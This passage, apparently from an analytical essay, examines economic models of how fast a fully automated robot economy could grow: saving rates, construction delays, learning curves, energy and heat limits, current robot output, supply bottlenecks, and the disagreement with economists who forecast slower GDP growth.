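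This is a cautious measure. While consumption stays at today's level, investment's share of output passes 60 percent by the second year. Consumption is now about four fifths of output, so total output must by then have roughly doubled at today's prices, although the electricity supply has not. But much of the increase is machinery, which would become cheaper as it became plentiful, so valuing it at 2017 prices would overstate how much the economy had grown.

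The results in the next table are more realistic because they include delays and consumption. Each cell gives the time utilities take to double, then the additional time they take to double again.

| Share of output that people save | No construction delay | Half a year | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 2.4 years, then 1.4 | 4.1, then 1.9 | 5.6, then 2.2 |
| At most 50% | 2.6 years, then 1.9 | 4.3, then 2.3 | 5.8, then 2.6 |
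| At most 30% | 3.8 years, then 2.8 | 5.3, then 3.2 | 6.7, then more than 3.3 |

If people save 30 to 50 percent of output and the average delay is half a year, the first doubling takes 4.5 to 5.5 years, or a little less. The second takes about half as long as the first at 50 percent saving, and somewhat more than half as long at 30 percent. Even if people save only 20 percent, close to what the US invests now, utilities double in under six years if new plant starts work at once.

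Saving more than about 70 percent makes no difference. In the early years, the machine shops and steelworks are already working at full capacity, so investors have nothing to buy with the extra money.

Leaving out the slow first doubling makes a ten-year forecast more than twice as large. If people save half of output, construction delays average half a year, and the third doubling takes as long as the second, utilities grow about 11-fold over the decade. A constant rate of 0.32 per year from the first day would give 25-fold growth, and a rate of 0.59 would give about 365-fold growth.

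Binder's times are probably too short for an economy that also has to replace fossil fuels, because the industries in this model keep using the fuels they use today. Electrifying everything would raise electricity demand by 42 percent. An economy of twice the present size would then need 2.8 times today's electricity instead of twice. On the path with 50 percent saving and half-year delays, reaching that level takes about 5.5 years instead of 4.3, even if solar plants needed no more capital than the power stations they replaced.

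Binder mentions two other errors, which work in opposite directions. The model starts with a mature automated economy and a planner who knows what to do, whereas real investors may hesitate and early robot crews may build slowly. But by the time full automation is possible, companies may already have spent years expanding the industries that make chips, machinery and power equipment. Binder does not try to estimate either effect.

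### Why scrapping old capital helps so little

The US has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment. Much of it is housing, shops, offices and hospitals, which a fast-growing economy would build fewer of. It seems wasteful to wait years for new factories when so much capital already exists.

Binder lets his planner demolish existing capital and reuse a fraction of its parts. For example, the planner could convert a car plant's building and strip its machines for components. Even if the planner recovers an unrealistically high fraction, utilities double only a few months sooner. The gain is small because most existing capital is busy making things people need, and the planner has promised not to reduce living standards. Most of the surplus is housing, which can't be turned into equipment such as transformers. Letting people postpone purchases of durable goods, such as cars, also makes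 a negligible difference.

The result depends on that promise. A government at war might break it, as several did in the 1940s. It would then have more factories to convert, but still few extra power stations.

### How the number of robots rises

The number of robots grows much faster than electricity during the transition. With emergency utilization and no construction delays, the model has almost no robots at the start, more than 20 million around the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. After that, robots and everything else in the model double about once a year. Binder considers the early part of this path broadly comparable to supply-chain forecasts for humanoid robots.

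At $30,000 each, 20 million robots cost $600 billion, a little over 2 percent of one year's US GDP. Robots are a small part of what the economy has to build, so producing them does not delay the transition. As in the Solow model with robots, the number of robots is a poor indicator of the size of the economy for the first few years.

### Whether competition forces people to reinvest

Binder doubts that the Ramsey rule, or any other model of saving, can be trusted in a society changing this fast. A military build-up would raise saving, while attractive new consumer goods or the fear that there might be no future to save for would lower it.

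He nevertheless expects strong pressure towards high saving, because the rule describes one planner choosing for an isolated economy, whereas real countries and firms have rivals. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of two countries of equal size whose economies could each grow at 0.80 per year. One reinvests everything, and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces more than twice as much as the second. By the same arithmetic, it produces more than seven times as much after five years. In his interview with Moorhouse, Binder argued that competition makes it hard for anyone to deliberately hold down growth.

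The same thing can happen inside a country without any rivalry. Suppose the owners of 1 percent of all capital reinvest everything and their capital grows at 0.59 per year, while everyone else's grows at 0.20. Average saving rises even if nobody changes their habits, because the first group's share of capital keeps growing. That group owns half of all capital after about 12 years, and from then on the economy's growth rate is closer to theirs than to everyone else's.

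High saving need not mean hardship. In Binder's transition model, people who keep their consumption at today's level are saving nearly 90 percent of output by the fourth year, because output has grown so much. Within a few years, people who save 60 to 80 percent of output consume more than low savers do.

The argument from competition is persuasive that saving will rise, but much weaker about how far. A country gains an advantage over its rivals only if it can turn factories into national power, and a government that feels safe may prefer to let its citizens spend. Voters can also tax fortunes that grow at 59 percent a year. Countries differ widely in how much they invest today, and those that save little have mostly survived, though at today's returns a difference in saving takes decades to matter.

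### Models in which the response of saving decides the result

Other economists treat the amount of saving as the main unknown. Fernández-Villaverde models the effect of saving on growth in *Saving for the Machines* (2026). Growth in his model reaches 11.7 percent a year if households choose their saving optimally, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026). If saving stays at 23 percent, the model's benchmark for the US in 2025, the same improvements in technology produce growth of only 2.2 percent. The economy doubles in about six years in the first case and about 32 in the second.

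Saving rises in the optimal case mainly because automation gives capital a larger share of income. In the model, the inflation-adjusted interest rate on ten-year loans jumps from 5.1 to 13.6 percent when automation arrives. The actual rate on US government bonds was 2.77 percent on the day the results appeared, so markets were not pricing in such a jump.

In Binder's transition model, by contrast, an economy that saves 20 or 30 percent still doubles within several years. The difference is probably largely due to how much a unit of capital produces. Suppose 8 percent of capital wears out each year in a simple AK economy. If the return after wear is 13.6 percent, a unit of capital produces 0.216 units of output a year. Saving 23 percent of that adds 5 percent to the capital stock, which does not cover the wear. If the return is 70 percent, as in Binder's table before construction delays, the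 same saving rate adds 18 percent, and capital grows at 0.10 per year. The saving response therefore determines whether the economy explodes when machines pay back slowly, but only how fast it explodes when they pay back within a year or two.

A fixed saving rate is an odd assumption for an economy whose income is moving from workers to owners. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, expects AI to shift income towards capital owners, who save a larger part of it. On this view, saving would rise even without foresight or competition.

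The shift could also run short of funding partway through, because workers save too, and automation that cuts their wages reduces the saving that pays for more automation. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, define "breakaway" as the point at which income from machines and other capital generates enough saving to pay for further automation without workers' saving. Suppose that owners save half of their income and that continued automation requires investment of 30 percent of output. If capital earns a third of all income, owners' saving covers only about 17 percent of output, and workers must save the other 13 percent. Once capital earns 60 percent of income, owners can fund all of the investment.

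Edhan and Hellman find that automating more tasks can bring an economy closer to breakaway even when it slightly reduces output, as long as it moves enough income to people who save. Their condition is about the money available for investment, so it does not predict a growth rate. But it is a reason to expect slower growth while workers still earn most of the income and faster growth later.

Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, worries that if investment takes a much larger share of output, the consumer market will shrink and companies may earn too little from new AI products to keep developing them. Suppose saving jumps from 20 to 50 percent of output. Consumption falls by more than a third and recovers only when output has grown by 60 percent, which takes about a year and a half at a growth rate of 0.32 per year. Firms that sell to households face a real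 danger during that time. The concern does not apply to an economy with fixed technology, where nobody has to invent anything and machine makers sell mostly to each other.

Many households could not save more even if the returns were excellent. In the benchmark calculation that EconoTimes reports, people living pay cheque to pay cheque lose the equivalent of two fifths to two thirds of their consumption. Fernández-Villaverde estimates that temporarily keeping their consumption on its previous trend would cost at most a fifth of GDP. If a government took all of that from investment, cutting saving in Binder's model from 50 to 30 percent of output, the first doubling would take 5.3 years instead of 4.3.

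## Letting technology improve until the Earth's limits are reached

The growth rates so far are based on today's production methods. But manufacturers get better with practice, and they would get a lot of practice in an economy that doubled every year or two. If capital gets cheaper as the economy grows, each doubling takes less time than the one before, until growth reaches a physical limit.

### Experience curves

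An experience curve describes how the cost of a product falls as manufacturers make more of it. Each time cumulative production (the total made so far) doubles, the cost falls by roughly the same fraction:

cost = c₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−1/n)

Q is cumulative production, c₀ is the cost when Q equals Q₀, and n is the number of doublings of Q needed to halve the cost. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the fall in solar panel prices at about 20 percent per doubling, so n is 3.1. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if robots followed the same curve, a 100,000-fold increase in cumulative production would cut their cost by 97.5 percent. A $100,000 robot would then cost about $2,500.

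No one has reliable data of this kind for robots, so *The Industrial Explosion* collects estimates from other industries. The last column shows them as the cost reduction per doubling.

| Industry | Doublings that halve the cost | Cost reduction per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7 to 50% |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24 to 50% |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7 to 29% |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 13 to 29% |
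| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | 7 to 29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 | 50% |

From these, Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots will probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles.

The range is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. ARK Invest did not publish its raw data. The figures for agriculture, chips and the whole economy come from Bloom and colleagues (2020), who studied research effort instead of production. They found that research effort had to double about three times for the economy's productivity to double. This finding is equivalent to an experience curve only if research effort grows in step with production.

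Even when an experience curve fits the data well, it doesn't establish why prices fell. Solar production and solar research both grew for decades, so prices could have followed the same curve if research had caused the entire decline. The cause matters for a forecast because building panels ten times as fast gives manufacturers ten times as much practice per year but doesn't make a laboratory experiment finish sooner.

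Prices at Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, suggest slower learning than ARK Invest's figure. The company sold five humanoids in 2023 at nearly 600,000 yuan each, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. By the end of 2025 it had sold 5,632, or about ten doublings of cumulative sales, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026) gives an average price of 167,600 yuan for the first three quarters of 2025. The price therefore halved about once every five or six doublings, and part of the fall came from selling smaller models. However, five sales are a poor starting point for a trend, and prices can fall faster or slower than costs.

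### Why the doublings add up to a finite time

Suppose the first doubling takes T years and the growth rate doubles after every n doublings. The first n doublings take nT years, the next n take half as long, and the n after that take a quarter as long. The total is

nT × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2nT

If n is 3 and T is one year, all future growth happens within six years. The table compares values of n, with T kept at one year. Davidson and Hadshar think the Earth has room for roughly thirty doublings.

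| n | First 10 doublings | First 30 doublings | All doublings | Doubling time after 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 2 years | 0.03 seconds |
| 3 | 5.4 years | 6.0 years | 6 years | 9 hours |
| 5 | 7.5 years | 9.8 years | 10 years | 6 days |
| 10 | 10 years | 17.5 years | 20 years | 6 weeks |
| No learning | 10 years | 30 years | No limit | 1 year |

In reality, costs would fall gradually instead of halving all at once. If the growth rate starts at g₀ and rises smoothly, the number of robots is

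N = N₀ / (1 − t/t\*)^n, where t\* = n/g₀

With n at 3 and g₀ at 0.69 per year, N becomes infinite after 4.3 years. Economists call this hyperbolic growth. Erdil and Besiroglu derive it from a model in which an automated economy funds its own research. They use the same estimate from Bloom and colleagues, so their model also implies an n of about 3.

Nothing physical can become infinite, so the formula must eventually fail. A doubling time of 0.03 seconds is absurd, and even nine hours looks doubtful. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the shortest possible doubling time is days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such comparisons weak evidence, since no one knows whether the analogy holds for machines.

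The speed limit has little effect on the total time, because most of that time goes into the first few doublings, when growth is still slow. If n is 3, 30 doublings take 6 years without a limit. They take 6.5 years if no doubling can take less than 16 days, the figure for Binder's minimal solar power system, and 7.7 years if the minimum is six weeks.

An error in T matters much more, because the total time is proportional to T. Binder's estimate of 26 months, which allows for consumption, gives a total of 13 years. The 4.7-year doubling time for an economy that runs on today's solar panels and batteries gives 28 years.

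The total is also finite only if production drives the improvement. Davidson and Hadshar think robot technology now doubles in efficiency every one to four years. If the growth rate doubled at that pace regardless of production, it would never become infinite. But with an initial doubling time of one year, 30 doublings would still take only 4.5 to 10.5 years.

### How many robots the Earth could power

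If energy is what limits the number of robots, as Davidson and Hadshar expect, the ceiling depends on sunlight, which reaches the Earth at a rate of about 2 × 10^17 watts. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If robots became as efficient as bodies and used 5 percent of the sunlight, the Earth could support

(0.05 × 2 × 10^17) / 100 = 10^14 robots

That is more than 10,000 robots for every person alive. Manufacturers had built fewer than 100,000 humanoids when Davidson and Hadshar wrote in 2025, so Davidson and Hadshar estimated that the number could grow by a factor of a billion, or about 30 doublings.

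Probably fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots have been built so far. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) counts 16,000 installations in 2025, and DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) adds more than 38,000 shipments in the first three quarters of 2026. With a small allowance for earlier years, the total is about 55,000, which leaves room for 31 doublings. Counts vary widely, however. Counterpoint's figures imply about 22,000 shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026, while an industry report described in Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) puts shipments from China alone at more than 40,000.

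The disagreement hardly matters here, because counting twice as many robots today removes only the last doubling. That doubling takes a year if the robots double annually, and about nine hours if n is 3.

### Robots have more room to grow than the economy

Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of 10^14 robots covers only the robots' bodies, not the computers, furnaces and lorries they work with. By Binder's figures, a robot and its share of a server use about 1.4 kilowatts today. The world uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, or 5.7 kilowatts for each of its roughly 3.5 billion workers. If every robot also needed 5.7 kilowatts for its equipment, 5 percent of sunlight would support about 1.4 trillion robots, about one-seventieth of Davidson and Hadshar's estimate.

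Starting from 55,000 robots, that is still about 25 doublings, mainly because there are almost no robots today. The first 16 only bring the number of robots up to the number of human workers. After that, the economy as a whole can grow about 400-fold, which takes fewer than nine doublings.

This weakens Davidson and Hadshar's argument that doubling times could fall to hours before the Earth is full. They extend the experience curve over a billionfold increase in robots, but steelmakers and builders have already been mass-producing for more than a century, and their output cannot grow a billionfold. Five percent of sunlight is 500 times present energy use, so steel and construction output can double about nine times if each unit needs as much energy as now. If n is 3, nine doublings make growth eight times as fast, which shortens a one-year doubling time to six or seven weeks.

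Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge part of the problem when they warn that growth could slow if another type of capital improves more slowly than robots and has no good substitute. Construction, for example, makes up about a fifth of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Suppose a fifth of the cost of new capital never falls, while the rest halves every three doublings. Growth would then be only 3.3 times as fast after nine doublings, and could never be more than five times as fast.

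### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. This has little effect on the climate today, but it would matter if energy use kept doubling. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an extreme case in which nuclear fusion produces half as much power as the sunlight falling on the Earth. They calculate the warming from the Stefan–Boltzmann law, under which a warmer planet radiates more heat into space:

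temperature = [(S(1 − α)/4 + F)/σ]^(1/4)

S is the strength of sunlight, α is the share of it that the Earth reflects, F is the extra heat per square metre and σ is a physical constant. They estimate the warming at about 25°C. The formula gives 27°C if F is half of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and 37°C if it is half of all the sunlight that arrives.

The table applies the formula to an economy that doubles its energy use every year and gets that energy from fusion or another source that adds heat. It starts from MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate that people use about 0.01 percent as much energy as Earth receives from sunlight.

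| Years of annual doubling | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.01°C |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.3°C |
| 8 | 9 | 2.3°C |
| 10 | 35 | 9°C |
| 12 | 140 | 31°C |

Waste heat would go from negligible to disastrous in about five years. The formula leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour in the air, so the true warming would be greater. Oceans take decades to warm, so an economy growing this fast could pass a dangerous level of energy use well before anyone felt the full effect.

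### Land for solar panels

Solar panels on the ground avoid most of this warming, because the sunlight they capture would have heated the Earth anyway. They add heat mainly where they are darker than the surface they cover, as in a pale desert. But they need a lot of space.

Panels like Binder's, which produce 40 watts per square metre, would have to cover 250 million square kilometres to supply 5 percent of sunlight as electricity. The Earth has only about 150 million square kilometres of land. Panels on a tenth of that land would supply 30 times present energy use, which is about five doublings, or six or seven if one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel, as Binder assumes.

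MacAskill and Moorhouse are more optimistic. They estimate that people could increase energy use a hundredfold by capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2 percent of the oceans. But this counts all the sunlight as usable energy. If solar panels produced 40 watts per square metre, they would have to cover about a seventh of the oceans. MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that such an expansion would take 20 billion tonnes of copper if solar plants were built as they are today, about three times what they think all deposits contain. They expect better mining or substitutes to make up the difference.

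Growth could continue in space even after it reaches energy limits on Earth. By one estimate, solar farms in space could increase energy use more than a billionfold, and energy used there would not heat the Earth.

### Comparing the limits

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow about 1,100-fold, or three orders of magnitude, by dividing 4.4 × 10^16 watts of sunlight by 4 × 10^13 watts of energy use. Davidson and Hadshar's 5 percent of sunlight allows a similar increase of about 500-fold, but the two estimates are close only by chance. Erdil and Besiroglu count all the sunlight, but their figure for it is less than a quarter of Davidson and Hadshar's, and their figure for energy use is about twice the one used here. If all the sunlight is counted, using the larger figure for sunlight and the smaller one for energy use, energy use could grow by four orders of magnitude.

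The next table assumes that the economy needs as much energy and land per unit of output as it does now. The third column also gives the number of years if each doubling takes one year.

| Limit | Largest economy (times today's) | Doublings | Years if n is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on a tenth of all land | 30 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Built-up areas on all habitable land | 67 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Waste heat that warms the Earth by 2°C | 220 | 8 | 5.0 |
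| 5 percent of sunlight | 500 | 9 | 5.2 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for energy | 1,100 | 10 | 5.4 |
| All sunlight | 10,000 | 13 | 5.7 |

The highest limit is more than 300 times the lowest, but an economy with learning reaches the two less than two years apart, compared with about eight years without learning. A forecaster can therefore predict roughly when growth will end without knowing which limit will end it.

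### How growth slows near a ceiling

An economy would not grow at full speed until it hit a limit and then stop. The logistic curve is the simplest description of a gradual slowdown. If N is the size of the economy as a multiple of today's, and C is the ceiling, then

growth rate = g × (1 − N/C)

The growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already used up. Starting from N = 1, the economy's size after t years is

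N = C / (1 + (C − 1) × e^(−gt))

The table uses a ceiling of 500 and a g of 0.69 per year, without any learning.

| Size of economy (times today's) | Growth rate (per year) | Years to reach it | Years without a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 32 | 0.65 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 128 | 0.52 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| 250 | 0.35 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 450 | 0.07 | 12.1 | 8.8 |

The ceiling delays the first three doublings by about a week in total. Raising it to 5,000 would cut that delay to less than a day, so someone forecasting the first few years can ignore a ceiling this high. But if the economy could grow only tenfold, the first three doublings would take more than five years.

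The logistic curve probably understates how much land and ore slow growth early on. The economy uses the best land and ore first, so growth slows a little with every doubling. The curve suits a limit such as total sunlight, where the last square kilometre of panels can be nearly as good as the first.

Learning and the ceiling can go into one formula:

growth rate = g₀ × N^(1/n) × (1 − N/C)

Learning speeds growth up at first, but the ceiling later slows it down. Growth is fastest when the economy reaches 1/(n + 1) of the ceiling, which is a quarter if n is 3. In that case, if the ceiling is 500 times the economy's present size and the doubling time starts at one year, growth peaks when the economy is 125 times its present size, with a doubling time of a little over three months. The peak growth rate depends heavily on n. The shortest doubling time is about three days if n is 1 and about six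 months if n is 5.

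## Checking a forecast against observed growth and rival forecasts

A forecast built from these formulas describes an economy that nobody has seen, so nobody can test its long-run growth rate directly. A forecaster can still check its starting numbers and first few years against today's robot industry, and work out why other economists get different answers from similar models.

### How fast robots are multiplying now

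The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade association, publishes the usual count of industrial robots. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that 5 million were at work in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier and over twice as many as seven years before. Factories installed about 600,000 robots that year, but the total rose by only about 410,000, so roughly 190,000 went out of use. The IFR expects yearly installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. If robots keep wearing out at the same pace, about 7 million will be at work that year, and the total will still be doubling about every eight years.

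Output of newer kinds of robot is growing much faster. Epoch AI estimated the 2025 output of five kinds and its doubling time since 2022.

| Kind of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
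| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |

The humanoid trend has held in 2026. Doubling every six months would mean about 64,000 humanoids this year, with about 39,000 of them in the first nine months. DIGITIMES reports just over 38,000 for those months. Counts vary so much between sources that a growth rate should be calculated using figures from the same source for both years.

Few of these humanoids do the kind of work the forecasts are about. Entertainment, education, research and data collection accounted for more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026, according to 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. Another 19 percent were for guiding visitors and shoppers. Manufacturing accounted for 13 percent and logistics for 5 percent, about 4,000 robots in total. Epoch AI considers the six-month doubling time anomalous because so few of the robots do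 this kind of work and because the trend started from almost nothing. Extending the trend to 2031 gives about 75 million humanoids a year.

### What the comparison can test

Robotic arms already help to make other robots, but people still run the factories, so a larger stock of robots adds little to how many the industry can make next year. Growth now depends on how many robots customers want and how fast suppliers can hire and build. Neither the slow growth in robotic arms nor the boom in humanoids can therefore confirm or refute a long-run rate of 0.59 per year.

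Comparing the forecast with observed growth does test how fast supply chains can expand while people staff them. Sales or installed capacity of ordinary products have doubled quickly without any such automation. World sales of electric cars roughly doubled in 2021, smartphone sales grew by about 70 percent in 2010, and the world's solar capacity rose from one terawatt to two between 2022 and 2024.

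Some industries have grown even faster in wartime. Epoch AI looked at cases in which demand suddenly jumped. US output of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it, doubling about every eight months. Synthetic rubber went from no growth to 4.65-fold a year, though it took four years to build that industry from almost nothing. These industries took workers, steel and machine tools from the rest of the economy, which did not double every year. Their growth is therefore good evidence of how fast a small sector can expand inside a large economy, but not of how fast the whole economy can grow.

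Epoch AI then asked how many humanoids the world could make if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. It considers 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would need things to go unusually well. New factories take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, so construction would take up much of 2028.

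This provides a check on Binder's transition model, in which the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year. If annual output grows at a constant rate from 200,000 at the end of 2027, Epoch AI's starting figure, to 7.5 million three years later, about 6 million robots are built in those three years. At the same growth rate, the total would reach about 20 million by the end of the fourth year. The two estimates agree even though one counts gearboxes and the other uses purchases between industries. Epoch AI leaves out robots that build robots, so the agreement suggests that the early part of Binder's path doesn't depend on them.

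### Shortages that investment can clear

Some limits are already slowing the construction of data centres. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025. Its World Energy Outlook found that they were being held back by delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging (the step that joins finished chips to each other and to a circuit board). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) had already described tightening bottlenecks and a "scramble for solutions."

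Data centres use less than 2 percent of the world's electricity, and their consumption is projected to grow by about 500 terawatt-hours in five years. The first doubling of the world's total supply would add about 30,000 terawatt-hours in roughly the same time, nearly 60 times as much. This gap is a strong reason to doubt any forecast in which the economy grows at its long-run rate from the first year.

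A shortage may also lower the long-run growth rate, depending on what would end it. If more factories would end it, investment will eventually remove the shortage, so it delays growth without lowering the long-run rate.

| Constraint | What would relieve it | How long it could last |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers and other power equipment | More factories | Years |
| Memory and chip packaging | More factories, which are slow to build and adjust | Years |
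| Precision gearboxes for robots | More factories; output could rise 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand jumped | Years |
| Grid connections | More power lines and faster approval | As long as governments keep approval slow |
| Heavy rare earths | More mines, or motors that do without them | Years, at a rising cost |
| Land and sunlight | Nothing on Earth | Permanently |

Grid connections are the hardest to classify because robots could string the cables but not grant the permits. A wait that never gets shorter has the same effect as a construction delay. Under the one-line formula, increasing the average delay for new capital from six months to two years would reduce growth at emergency utilization from 0.59 to 0.37 per year.

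Rare earths could become a problem within a few years. According to Policy Gradients' *The robot boom has a magnet problem*, making 1.4 million humanoids a year would take 1.7 percent of the present supply of heavy rare earths, and making 10 million would take about 12 percent. If output reached 25 million, as in the fourth year of the calculation above, the share would be about 30 percent. Mines could eventually expand to meet that demand. Export controls are a more immediate danger, because they could stop robot production in the West while it continued in China.

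### The case for growth of 4 to 5 percent

Many economists expect far slower growth than any of the rates calculated so far. Moll and Imas (2026) argue in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous. They have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

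They expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively. They also accept the mathematics, and show that an extended Solow model, of the kind they teach to undergraduates, produces explosive growth once machines replace labour. But they object that such models make five assumptions, all of which have to hold. A forecast of physical output with fixed technology requires only some of these assumptions.

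| Assumption | Does the fixed-technology forecast need it? |
|---|---|
| Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy | Only through the industries that make capital, materials and energy |
| People keep spending heavily on what machines produce | No, unless the forecast is about GDP |
| Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it | Yes |
| AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of value | Yes |
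| AI automates research, so technology improves explosively | No |

The third assumption is the most serious problem for a forecast with high saving. The Foundation for American Innovation essay argues that if owners spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption, profits would collapse and the economy would fill with unused capital like China's empty cities. Low consumption alone would not cause this, because machine makers sell mostly to each other. But everyone invests because they expect future growth, so a loss of confidence could stop that growth.

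Moll and Imas also suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before working out the yearly growth rate. Growth of 4.7 percent a year doubles output in that time, and 16.6 percent raises it tenfold. The same test makes the forecasts of yearly doubling look less plausible. A rate of 0.32 per year makes the economy about 120 times as large after 15 years, and a rate of 0.59 makes it about 7,000 times as large. At today's energy use per unit of output, the larger of these economies would need more energy than 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could supply.

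### Weak links in the historical data

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) reach an even lower number from US history. In their version of the weak-link model, firms automate a task when machines become cheaper than people. The switch adds nothing to productivity, because the two cost the same at that moment. Productivity rises afterwards because machines have been improving at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at any given task, so an automated task keeps getting cheaper.

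If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, an estimated 87 percent of the productivity growth in US private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

When Jones and Tonetti project the model forward, automation speeds up research, which in turn speeds up automation. Even so, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if automation continues its historical pattern. If growth rose evenly to that level from 2 percent now, incomes would roughly triple by 2075. In a second scenario, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. Output then becomes infinite, but not until around 2060, and growth explodes only when the last weak links disappear.

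The projections depend on estimates of which tasks firms automated each year. Jones and Tonetti got these estimates from an AI research tool, ChatGPT's Deep Research, and call the measurement "heroic". The larger problem is that the past may not be a guide at all, because earlier machines each took over a few tasks, whereas the robots in these forecasts can do any job a person can.

The Foundation for American Innovation essay also relies on history, but describes a different pattern. It cites evidence that technology raises productivity by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage, and that inventions such as electricity occasionally increase that amount. The essay therefore predicts a temporary, possibly dramatic, speed-up from AI and argues that growth is unlikely to stay at 30 percent a year. This is a reason to doubt that improving technology would produce a long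 explosion in growth, but an economy that grows by copying its machines can do so without better technology.

### The reply from those who expect yearly doubling

Binder accepts that human services will become expensive compared with goods, but his forecast covers only physical output. He responds to the objection that weak links will limit growth by arguing that displaced workers can do the tasks that still need people.

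That reply is weaker against Jones and Tonetti than it seems. Workers in their model can already move freely to the tasks that machines cannot do, but growth is still slow because machines take over the tasks gradually, over decades. Binder's example, by contrast, starts with robots that can do 19 tasks out of 20. The two sides disagree more about how quickly machines will learn to do the work than about what happens afterwards.

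Binder also treats slow adoption as a minor matter. He argues that nobody knows whether AI that matches people will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few more years hardly count. He expects such AI to spread through the economy much as newly arrived skilled workers would. Moll and Imas reject that comparison and expect long and variable lags in adoption. A delay of a few years matters a great deal in a forecast for the next 15 years, though it may be unimportant in one for the century.

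The next table shows how much, assuming that output grows at 2 percent a year until full automation arrives and then follows Binder's transition path with 50 percent saving and half-year construction delays. The table uses the path for electricity and other utilities as a proxy for the size of the economy.

| Years until full automation | Output after 15 years (times today's) | Average growth over the 15 years |
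|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30% a year |
| 5 | 12 | 18% a year |
| 10 | 3.0 | 8% a year |
| 12 | 2.1 | 5% a year |
| More than 15 | 1.3 | 2% a year |

Someone who accepts every number in Binder's model but expects full automation in 12 years forecasts about the same output 15 years from now as Moll and Imas do. They would still disagree about the final three years, when that person expects output to grow about 17 percent a year. Moll and Imas could also win their bet even if the economy starts doubling every two years in the 2040s.

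No growth model can predict when AI could keep growing its own population if every human died. In the interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, considers this nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it may never happen.

### Why GDP could miss an industrial explosion

Part of the disagreement is that Binder forecasts physical output, while Moll and Imas forecast GDP. To calculate real GDP growth, statisticians average the growth rates of different products, weighting each by its share of current spending. If a product becomes so cheap that people spend little on it, further growth in its output adds little to real GDP growth.

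Suppose people initially spend half their money on machine-made goods and half on services from other people, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two. The supply of goods then starts doubling every year, while the supply of services stays the same.

| Years | Output of goods (times today's) | Goods' share of spending | Growth rate of real GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.35 |
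| 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 8 | 11% | 0.08 |
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 0.02 |

People could have 32 times as many goods after five years as at the start, with GDP still growing at about its present pace. More generally, according to a note in Epoch AI's newsletter, real GDP growth could fall even under full automation and growth that is explosive in every intuitive sense.

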